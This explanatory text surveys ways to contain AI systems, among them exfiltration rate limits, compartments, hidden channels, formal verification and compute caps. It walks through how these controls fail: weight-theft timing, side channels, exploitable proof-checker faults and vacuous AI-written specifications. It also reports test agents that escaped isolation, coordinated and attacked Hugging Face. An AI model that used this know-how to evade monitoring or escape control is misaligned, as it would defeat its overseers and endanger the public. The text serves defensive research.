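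These limits depend on someone setting them up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment. Even a correctly configured list of approved destinations can permit more than its author intended. An outside researcher reported a flaw to Anthropic that let files leave a user's workspace through an approved destination. The network check worked as designed, but the approved service offered functions that the check's designers had not considered when they approved it. Anthropic now treats each approved destination as a grant of every function available there. By that standard, even a short list of large services may grant a very large number of permissions.

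Anthropic also wrote in a February 2026 risk report that it did not expect to give its Claude Opus 4.6 model higher security permissions than a single employee has, at least without further safeguards. This limits what one copy can do with its own access. But if a company runs thousands of copies, their combined access can be far greater than any employee's, so the company would also need to limit the total.

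### How fast data can leave

Some limits cap an amount instead of ruling out a kind of action. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The files are very large, and sending them out over a slow connection like the data line described earlier would take a long time, which gives the operators a chance to notice.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced what it described as preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). Security systems can block traffic when unusual use of the connection suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who has already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal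 the weights undetected. It did not give the rate of flow or the size of the weights.

The arithmetic is simple. A file of size S leaving at rate r takes a time t = S / r. As an illustration, suppose the weights occupy 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 megabyte per second:

- t = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

If the thief compresses the file to a tenth of its size, or steals a smaller model that is nearly as good, the time falls to about 1.2 days. A security team that needs three days to discover and stop a theft would then be too slow, although it could have stopped the theft of the original full-size file.

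Normal traffic can also help the defender. If legitimate users take up 0.9 of the 1 megabyte per second, a thief who wants to avoid disrupting their service has only 0.1 left, and stealing the terabyte takes about 116 days. A thief who uses the whole connection finishes sooner but cuts off the users, who will probably complain. However, a company with a large business has to set a high limit to meet its customers' needs.

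The guarantee covers only large objects. At the same illustrative rate, a 20-character password takes 20 millionths of a second to leave, and a message persuading an employee to do something takes little longer. A takeover in which the system stays on its owners' computers needs no large transfer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims only that these controls would make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy its own weights out, and more likely that someone would catch it trying. Anthropic adds that none of its security and monitoring measures gives very strong assurance by itself.

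### How much an answer can carry

Operators who worry about small messages can restrict what a system can express. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) studies oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle might still manipulate its users through its answers. One of the paper's designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers.

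An AI system that can only choose among N answers written in advance by people conveys at most log₂ N bits per choice, or 10 bits for 1,024 answers. People can also read every answer before the system sees the question and delete any that look dangerous. If the system could write free text, they would have to recognize manipulation as they read it, and a superintelligence might write manipulation that they could not recognize.

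The limit applies to each answer, so the total grows with the number of questions. A thousand questions allow 10,000 bits, roughly as much as 200 words of plain text. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore want the oracle to maximize only its reward for the present question, so that it has no incentive to use one answer to prepare for another. Verifying the system's goals is much harder than verifying the length of a list. Even if the oracle doesn't meet this condition, the operators can limit the total by asking fewer questions.

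A few bits can also do harm if the decision is important. An investment fund might ask an oracle each morning whether to buy or sell. A one-bit answer is too short to persuade the fund's managers through clever wording, but if they always follow it, the oracle controls the fund's money. The limit doesn't protect them from acting on a wrong answer that was among the options they approved in advance.

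The same problem affects every limit on output, because other people and programs act on what a system produces. Computer scientists distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which also includes what it can cause others to do. Suppose an AI system only has permission to write notes in a shared document, and another program reads the document and carries out any line written as a command. The AI system's authority then includes everything the second program can do.

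An operator can inspect the second program to see what it does with the text. This is much harder when the reader is a person, who might be persuaded to do anything in their power. Restricting the AI system further does not solve this unless the person stops listening to it. Restricting the effects of the person's actions can help, as in the earlier example of a bank that pays only the suppliers on a fixed list.

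### How much computing power goes into training

A limit on computing power, or compute, is meant to stop people from creating certain AI systems. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a training run uses. If a dangerous capability requires a minimum amount of compute, and nobody can use that much, then nobody can create a system with that capability. This argument does not depend on how such a system would attack.

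Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Because the parties do not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they are used. Other proposals would build the enforcement into the chips. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its license, or it might exchange data at high speed only with a small fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could combine thousands of them for one large training run.

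These ideas were still proposals in October 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist, and a cap would not bind a developer in a country that refused to sign. One industry proposal, the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, used compute more modestly, as one of the measures that help determine which developers the rules would cover. In October, Anthropic said the framework focused on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, and that policymakers might also need to target the pace of development. It promised to publish options for doing so by January 15, 2027, or to explain why it had decided not to.

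Even a cap that everyone obeys gets weaker with time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes m times as much compute as the cap allows, and that the amount it takes falls by a factor of g every year. The cap then excludes the capability for t years, where:

- t = ln m / ln g

For a cap with a tenfold margin (m = 10), this gives:

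| Yearly factor by which the compute needed falls | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years |

The lowest rate in the table is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A December 2025 analysis from MIRI suggested that progress could be considerably faster, and the other two rates show what that would mean for a cap.

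All three results assume that the rate applies to the capability the cap is meant to prevent. Epoch's estimate is based on how well models predict text, but the compute needed for a capability such as planning a long attack might fall faster or more slowly. A cap might also slow efficiency gains if researchers need large training runs to test their ideas. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' treaty could slow them further, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect someone working out a better algorithm.

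Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. That would bring back the difficulty that led Stix and colleagues to set capabilities aside. A regulator can measure compute before training starts, but compute becomes a less reliable guide to danger each year. Capabilities are more closely tied to danger, but nobody knows exactly which ones matter, and they can't be tested until the model exists.

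Governments could keep the original margin by lowering the cap as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to be 243 times lower after five years. A cap that began at the equivalent of a thousand chips running for a month would fall to about four chips running for a month, and inspectors would have to look for illegal training runs on machines small enough to fit in a cupboard. Lowering the cap also doesn't restrict models that developers have already trained. If one of those turns out to be dangerous, the government has to find and control every copy and the chips that could run it.

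## Separating systems so that one breach stays local

Limits on access sometimes fail. Operators can plan for this through compartmentalization, which means dividing a system into parts so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Operators do not have to predict which part an attacker will take over, or how.

### Dividing a system into compartments

To separate systems, the defender first divides the assets, such as data, machines and accounts, into compartments, keeping together only what has to work together. The defender then decides which compartments need to exchange anything, closes every other connection, and adds a check on what may pass through each one that remains. Finally, the defender works out what else an attacker with full control of one compartment could reach.

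Suppose a water company divides its computers into five compartments: an AI assistant's workspace, a document store, the billing system, the pump controls and an archive. If each could send data to every other, there would be 5 × 4 = 20 one-way connections. The company allows three:

- workspace → document store
- document store → billing system
- pump controls → archive

An attacker who takes over the assistant can reach the document store and, if every check along the way fails, the billing system. The map has no path from the workspace to the pumps, so the pumps are safe however the attacker got in. This holds only while the map stays accurate. An engineer might later connect the billing system to the pumps so that the company can cut off customers who do not pay. The workspace then has a path to all four other compartments, even though nobody has changed anything near it.

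Compartments limit the size of a loss, but they can make losses more frequent. Suppose a company keeps a million customer records in one store with a 5% chance of a breach each year, then divides them equally among ten stores, each with the same 5% chance. The expected loss stays at 50,000 records a year. The chance of losing some records rises from 5% to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while the chance of losing all of them in one year falls from 5% to about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰). Dividing the records is worthwhile when people can recover from small losses but not from a total one, as with AI takeover. However, the one-in-ten-trillion figure depends on the ten breaches being independent.

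### The reference monitor

Compartments are only as good as the checks between them. In his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether each attempt by a program to use something is allowed. He set three requirements for it:

- Every access goes through it, with no exceptions.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
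- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The first requirement is complete mediation, and the second is close to the isolation that Schneider assumes for his monitors. The third restricts what a monitor can check. A few lines of code can confirm that a payment is going to an account on a list. A monitor would have to understand language and people to confirm that a message will not mislead the employee who reads it, and nobody knows how to build such a monitor that is still small enough to verify. An AI model could attempt the job, but nobody can read its billions of numbers as they would read a program.

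Compartments therefore work best when the traffic between them is simple, such as a thermometer reading sent once a minute. Reports that an assistant sends for managers to act on are harder to check, even if a tamper-proof monitor examines every one.

### A helicopter with a hostile camera

Between 2012 and 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded an unusually demanding trial of compartmentalization as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. One group of engineers rebuilt the software of a hobbyist's quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. A red team of professional hackers tried to break in.

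Before the software was rebuilt, the red team took over the quadcopter in several ways and broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who worked on the rebuilding. The team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere. *HACMS*, DARPA's own account of the program, reports that the quadcopter's software was a single block, so an attacker who got into any piece of it had access to everything.

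Each aircraft had a flight computer, which flew it, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The engineers divided the mission computer into two compartments. One held the security-critical code, including the link to the flight computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on an ordinary copy of Linux. The engineers assumed that an attacker might already control this second compartment. seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had mathematically proved correct, kept the two compartments separate.

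On the quadcopter, one trusted component passed commands to the flight computer only after checking that they came from the ground station. The camera's compartment could communicate with the rest of the aircraft only through this component. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the program, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while the helicopter's original mission software had 87,000, not counting the Linux system it ran on.

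The trusted base, meaning everything the guarantee assumes works correctly but does not prove, was still larger than seL4's size suggests. It included the hardware, the component that checked commands, and the mostly unproved tool that assembled the finished software. The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system that nobody had proved correct. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had contact with the outside world only through the mission computer. Dividing the system into compartments meant they did not have to prove everything, but it also made the flight computer's security depend on the mission computer.

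The red team had the source code, the design documents and the results of the engineers' analysis. Its members even took part in design meetings, as Kathleen Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. They spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and did not get in. DARPA then gave them access to the camera's compartment, where they could run any code with full administrative rights. They could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

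In February 2017, the engineers repeated the test in flight with people on board. One attack started from an infected device plugged into a socket used for recording flight data. The other started in the camera software, as if a supplier had sabotaged it, and tried to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight. Darren Cofer said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that hackers might still interrupt the quadcopter's camera but could not reach its flight controls.

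Most of these accounts come from people who ran the program or did the rebuilding. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, also praises the aircraft's security, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end and that the program had treated some of those found at the start as out of scope. Both accounts can be true because the engineers did not rebuild everything.

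Some of the exclusions were large. The engineers did not try to prevent radio jamming, and they assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. An attacker who stole such a user's identity could therefore crash the aircraft with a valid command. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the quadcopter's checks on incoming messages protected it only against malformed ones. A harmful command in the correct format, from a sender with the right credentials, would pass. If an AI system were flying the helicopter, it would be on the trusted side of the barrier, so the barrier would not protect the helicopter from it.

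### Barriers that fail together

Defenders often put several barriers between an attacker and something valuable, hoping that at least one will hold. If three barriers each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that a fifth of each barrier's failures come from one cause that defeats them all. This is a common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs 2% of the time, and each barrier also fails for reasons of its own often enough to bring its total to 10%. With c for the chance of the shared cause, q for the chance that a barrier fails when the shared cause is absent, and n for the number of barriers:

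- c + (1 − c)q = 0.1, so with c = 0.02, q is about 0.082
- chance that all n barriers fail = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With three barriers, the shared cause makes it about twenty times as likely that all of them fail. Adding a fourth barrier hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which defeats every barrier. Halving the probability of that cause would help far more, reducing the probability that all three barriers fail to about 1%.

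Compartments can fail together for reasons that a map of their connections doesn't show. Two programs on the same chip are both exposed to a flaw in that chip. If one administrator holds the passwords to every compartment, an attacker who takes over that person's account can log in to all of them without breaching a barrier. A single faulty update may open every firewall a company has if they all come from one vendor. If one copy of an AI model works in a compartment and another copy inspects the traffic leaving it, a document that misleads the first will probably mislead the second too.

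Using different vendors, administrators and models reduces the overlap between systems, but it gives the company more products to maintain, each with its own flaws.

Barriers that share no parts can also tend to fail together because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past each one. Suppose nine attackers in ten are weak and get past any given barrier 5% of the time, while the tenth is strong and succeeds 55% of the time. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time on average, but all three fail together about 1.7% of the time (0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³), nearly always against the strong attacker. A failure rate measured mostly against weak attackers is therefore a poor guide to how three barriers would perform against a strong one. These calculations also assume that the shared cause of failure arises by chance, but an attacker who learns of it will exploit it deliberately.

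### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and ran tens of thousands of AI agents in environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents managed to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

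Both separations failed at the same component, a service that all the agents shared and that had some access to the outside. The boundary around the test did not fully cover that access, and as far as Wijk and colleagues understand it, no one had designed the service to keep its users' activity apart. An engineer who counted "no contact with other agents" and "no contact with the internet" as independent barriers would have overestimated the protection, because both depended on that service.

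Isolation had also limited how much the agents could learn. Once they could communicate, they divided up the work, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. Together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. A defender who calculates what one isolated agent can do may badly underestimate what a thousand agents can do when they share their results.

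Kang and Kim note that OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. The company had also received warnings. Its August 2026 technical report describes agents leaving messages for one another as early as May. In early July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. The staff took it offline, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses fixed, and restarted the tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another through the same component. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

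The damage also spread at Hugging Face. The agents had administrative control across several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running commands on one of the company's machines. In HACMS, by contrast, the red team began with full control of one compartment and could not leave it. The comparison is partly unfair to Hugging Face, because a company that processes files from the public needs far more connections than a helicopter's camera does. Some separations did hold. The agents took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal told OpenAI that its platform and the isolation around it were not compromised. OpenAI also reports no effect on its own customers' data.

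The evidence is limited because OpenAI was investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not check its report. They spent six days at the company and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though the agents were often unreliable. Both investigations still found that supposedly isolated agents communicated, reached the internet and attacked another company. Other test environments also failed in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, and the Press Trust of India reported in September that an OpenAI agent had contacted an outside chatbot during training.

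OpenAI's repairs follow Anderson's requirements fairly closely. The company is restricting or replacing the shared services so that none can be used to bypass the boundary, and adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. High-risk programs now run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around each test environment and one around the larger group of machines. However, if the same administrators can change both layers, a single cause could still make both fail.

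### Channels that nobody listed

Like Schneider's monitors, isolation replaces the list of attacks with a list of channels, and that list can also be incomplete. Engineers may miss a channel, or list one without realizing what it can carry. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents left some of their messages using only access the company had given them for another purpose.

Physical channels are easier to miss, since they may not appear in any design document. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an early case in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best, to connect transistors on a circuit board. They wanted it to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some circuits scored well by using the board's wiring as an aerial to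 pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplifying those signals instead of generating their own.

An inspector checking the parts list would not have found a radio, because nobody had put one on the board. The algorithm had no knowledge of radio and no plan to find an outside signal. It found the channel by trial and error because circuits that used it scored higher. An attacker who understands physics could look for such channels deliberately.

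A mathematical proof that programs are isolated can fail to cover some channels between them. The proofs for seL4 do not cover timing channels, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. When two programs share a processor, one may be able to signal to the other by varying when it is busy, without sending any data that a monitor could examine.

A hidden channel may be very slow. Like the limits on data flow described earlier, this slowness protects large files such as model weights, but it doesn't stop agents from agreeing on a plan through short messages.

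Defenders can remove many physical channels at once without listing them. Putting systems on separate computers removes the channels that depend on a shared processor, and a metal enclosure blocks most radio signals, whatever message they carry. Each measure covers only some kinds of channel. For example, the enclosure does not stop signals that travel along a power cable running through its wall.

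The list of channels also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, much as the connection between billing and pumps did at the water company. It recommends that organizations continually use their own AI agents to try to break the properties their security depends on. This should catch many mistakes sooner than an annual inspection would, but testing cannot prove that no gap remains.

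## Proving a property for every possible action

A mathematical proof can cover everything a system could do, including actions that nobody has thought of, whereas testing covers only a sample of its behavior. Researchers cannot yet prove much about an AI model itself, but a model acts on the world through ordinary software, and engineers know how to prove things about that software.

### An AI that might do anything

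Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this idea to agent frameworks, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. They assume nothing about the model's goals, training or intelligence. Their proof treats the model as an empty procedure that may return any action the framework's interface can express. The proof has to show that the framework allows only permitted effects, whichever action the model returns. They compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

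Suppose a company allows an agent to read only the files in one project folder. If the agent asks for a payroll file outside that folder, the framework blocks the request regardless of the reason for it, because it checks only where the file is.

An ordinary permission list does the same job if the code that enforces it has no mistakes. The proof is about that code.

### The soundness theorem

At each step, the framework starts in state s and the AI supplies an action a. The framework moves to a new state s′ and produces an event e, which is an effect on the outside world, or no effect if the framework refuses the action. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true for acceptable steps. In the example, Π is false for any step in which e is a read of a file outside the project folder.

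Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice. An abstract model M describes how it should behave, and a detailed model I describes how its code works. Each has its own version of the policy, Πₘ and Πᵢ. The theorem has two premises:

- **The abstract model is safe.** For every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, every step of M satisfies Πₘ.
- **The detailed model refines it.** I and M start in matching states. From matching states, every step that I can take with an action a has a counterpart that M can take with the same action, and both end in matching states again. If M's step satisfies Πₘ, then I's step satisfies Πᵢ.

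The conclusion is that every step of I satisfies Πᵢ, however the AI chooses its actions.

The proof takes any run of I and builds a matching run of M, one step at a time, using the same actions. M is safe for every sequence of actions, so this run of M is safe, and by the second premise the run of I is safe too. The proof treats the AI's strategy only as a sequence of actions. A more intelligent AI might choose a different sequence, but the proof covers every sequence.

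Applying the theorem to a real system also requires assuming that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework's interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is complete mediation again, and the proof does not establish it. An agent that found a flaw in the operating system could bypass the framework. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running a verified framework inside a conventional sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something gets around the framework.

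The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions that match the two models, the proof-checking tool and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's output to the framework. It does not include the AI model or its training.

### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building AI agents. They verified an interface with four types of action. Their policy had three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

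They had AI models write the specification and the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An AI that writes both can make the proof easy by writing a specification that demands very little. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property never sees the framework's code, so it cannot simply describe what the code already does. The results then have to pass three checks before the final attempt at verification:

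- The specification must be well formed.
- A version of the proof with its substance removed must fail.
- A version with a deliberately planted error must also fail.

Moon and Varshney tested two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to help answer questions, each with and without the barrier between the property and the code. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. The compiled program also behaved correctly on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions.

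One of the safety conditions in an accepted proof was worthless. In the document workflow, the sensitive action was opening a document, and the workflow kept its own list of the documents it had opened. The template for the safety property had no place for such a list. It had a list of tool calls instead, with this condition:

- for every t in the list of tool calls, t is on the approved list

With the barrier removed, the AI could see that the workflow's list and the template's list were separate, and it left the list of tool calls empty. A statement about every member of an empty list is automatically true, so the condition held whatever documents the agent opened, and it restricted nothing. The proof was still valid and passed all three checks.

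With the barrier in place, the AI recorded each opened document as if it were a tool call, so the condition did restrict which documents the agent could open. Moon and Varshney propose another check, that the lists in a safety condition can contain at least one item. This would catch the mistake here, but specifications can miss their purpose in other ways, and two workflows on a very small framework are not enough to show how often specifications do so.

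### Shells, advice and rules

A shell is a program that runs whatever command it receives. Suppose the company adds an action run(c) to the agent's interface, where c can be any command. Engineers can still prove that the framework only passes c to the shell, but the agent can now do anything the shell can do, including copying files, contacting another computer or installing a new program.

The company could confine the shell, but then the protection would come from whatever confines it. It could also replace the shell with a few specific actions, such as running the project's tests, but tests are programs, and an agent that can edit them can make them do something else. Programming agents are hard to limit in this way because their job is to write and run code, so the guarantee is strongest for agents with a narrow job.

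The method also cannot cover truthfulness or manipulation, because the framework, like Anderson's reference monitor, can check where a message is going but not whether it will mislead the reader. Moon and Varshney therefore limit their guarantee to properties that the framework can evaluate from the action, the event and the system's state.

A verified framework could stop an AI system from copying itself out through the framework, a step the Escape route requires. It would do much less against Capture, in which officials act on an AI system's behalf, or Handover, in which institutions voluntarily give decisions to AI systems, because both can happen entirely through permitted messages.

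In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose placing a rule-enforcing device between an AI system and the machine it controls, such as a car. The device checks every command against rules that someone has to write, and replaces any forbidden command with a safe alternative. They protect the rules with cryptography, assuming an attacker with unlimited intelligence and complete knowledge of the design. They estimate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years even if everyone on Earth contributed a powerful processor.

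That estimate covers only guessing. Someone might find a mathematical shortcut, so Wang and colleagues base their guarantee on standard assumptions about which calculations are hard. They also assume that attacks come only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that cover all foreseeable AI risks. The last assumption brings back the problem of the incomplete list, because the device permits any harmful command the rules don't forbid.

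### Can any program judge every program?

To make an unrestricted shell safe, a framework would have to decide whether any given command will cause harm. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no program can do this for every command. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops.

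Suppose somebody had written a function Harm(R, D) that always reports correctly whether a program R with input D will harm humans. Take any program T, which runs in isolation, and any input x, and build a new program:

- HaltHarm(T, x): run T on x, and when it stops, do something that harms humans

This program harms humans only if T stops. It follows that:

- Harm(HaltHarm, (T, x)) is true if and only if T stops on x

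The function Harm could then determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible, so no such function exists. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program, and conclude that containing one is impossible in principle.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in 2021. The response agrees that no procedure can judge every program but points out that engineers only need to judge particular ones. For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable, and mathematicians proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

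The impossibility result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. The control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise, so it may never refuse anything harmless. A defender who can tolerate unnecessary refusals has an easier task. They can run only those programs that come with a proof of safety, and refuse the rest. Finding a proof may be difficult or impossible, but checking one that somebody has supplied is a finite, mechanical task. If the checker works correctly, then:

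- accepted programs ⊆ safe programs

The rule rejects some safe programs. Kang and Kim note that some of these cannot be proved safe in the mathematical theory the checker uses.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this answer. They say that people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, and that restricting it to verifiable programs would make it useless for those problems. Their theorem does not establish this claim about what a safe system could do. Containment verification partly avoids the difficulty, because only the framework needs a proof and the AI inside can be any program. But an AI system that helps with an epidemic has to give people advice, and the proof does not cover what happens when they follow it. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a defender must give something up, but the defender can choose between a less useful AI and a less complete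 guarantee.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a defender could in principle check them all. Kang and Kim point out that real machines have billions of bits, so the defender still needs a proof that doesn't check the states one at a time.

### Where risk remains after a proof

According to Kang and Kim, a proof of a system's safety depends on four things it doesn't establish: the program that checked the proof, the mathematical theory behind it, the specification, and the match between the model and the deployed system.

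The checking program, or verifier, may accept an invalid proof. Lean is a proof checker that mathematicians and software engineers use, and its developers fixed several such faults in 2026. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI model helped find one of them, which the developers fixed in version 4.32.1. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which AI systems had found by trying to break the checker. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one of those three faults to prove a statement that is false by definition. In Lean's logic, anything follows from such a statement, so a checker with this fault could certify any program as safe.

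Finding these faults allowed the developers to repair them, but an AI system that has to submit its own proofs could use an undiscovered fault to get an unsafe program approved. Defenders can make this harder by checking each proof with a second, independently written checker. They can also prove that a checker is correct, or keep its core small enough for people to inspect. These measures lower the risk, but they don't show that no faults remain.

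The theory is the set of axioms and rules that the proof uses. If the axioms contradict one another, the theory can prove false statements. Consistency is enough to rule out a false proof of a safety property, which says that a program never does something bad. Suppose the theory proves such a property, but the program does the bad thing on input x₀ after s₀ steps. The theory can prove the result of any finite calculation, including this run of s₀ steps, so it would also prove that the program does the bad thing. A consistent theory cannot prove both. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so we must always take some of this on trust. This is probably the smallest of the four risks, because many proofs share the same theory and mathematicians have studied its consistency for about a century.

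A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it does not help if the specification is wrong, as it was for the empty list in the PocketFlow test. Mathematics has the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Its catalogue of the formal proofs lists their review status as unchecked. Lean can confirm that the theorem in a file follows from the definitions there, but Kang and Kim note that people still have to read those definitions to check whether the theorem is the one the manuscript claims.

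The deployed system may also be able to do things that the model leaves out. One example is WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved this exchange secure, but years later, in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could still undermine the encryption on a great many devices. The proof was valid, but it covered only the agreement on a key. The attack exploited how devices put the key into use, which the model left out.

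Kang and Kim make the same point about OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, where a shared service could do more than the test's designers had assumed. A proof based on the designers' assumptions would have been valid, but the agents would still have got out. People can reuse a good checker, theory and set of definitions for many systems, but they have to compare the formal model with reality for each system they deploy, and again whenever that system changes. An attacker gains by finding any difference before they do.

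### Guaranteed Safe AI

The interface of an agent framework is a small, artificial world that engineers designed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about the much larger world outside it, such as that an AI system's actions will not harm people. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
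- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it fails.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider testing too weak a basis for guarantees about powerful AI systems, and they compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They achieved this through calculation and safety margins, without proving that any bridge could not fall. The example is therefore better support for calculated limits on risk than for absolute guarantees.

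The world model needs to cover only what is relevant to the specification. For a medical research system, the specification might limit how harmful a newly designed molecule can be, so the model would cover what affects that harm. Engineers could write the model by hand for a simple machine. For something more complicated, they could use machine learning and have experts check the result. Of the options Dalrymple and colleagues consider, a learned simulator that nobody can inspect is the least safe, apart from having no world model at all.

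People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling each person as a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Moon and Varshney model the AI the same way. It is hard to decide how large the set should be. Hardly any advice is provably safe if the set includes everything a person could do after receiving it, but if the set includes only reasonable reactions, the proof doesn't cover cases where a clever message leads someone to act unreasonably.

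A world model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then:

- probability that the system meets the specification in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a guarantee of about 99.9%, while one in a thousand gives only about 37%. An attacker makes the error rate harder to estimate, because a model that is almost always right in ordinary use may be wrong much more often in the unusual situations the attacker seeks out.

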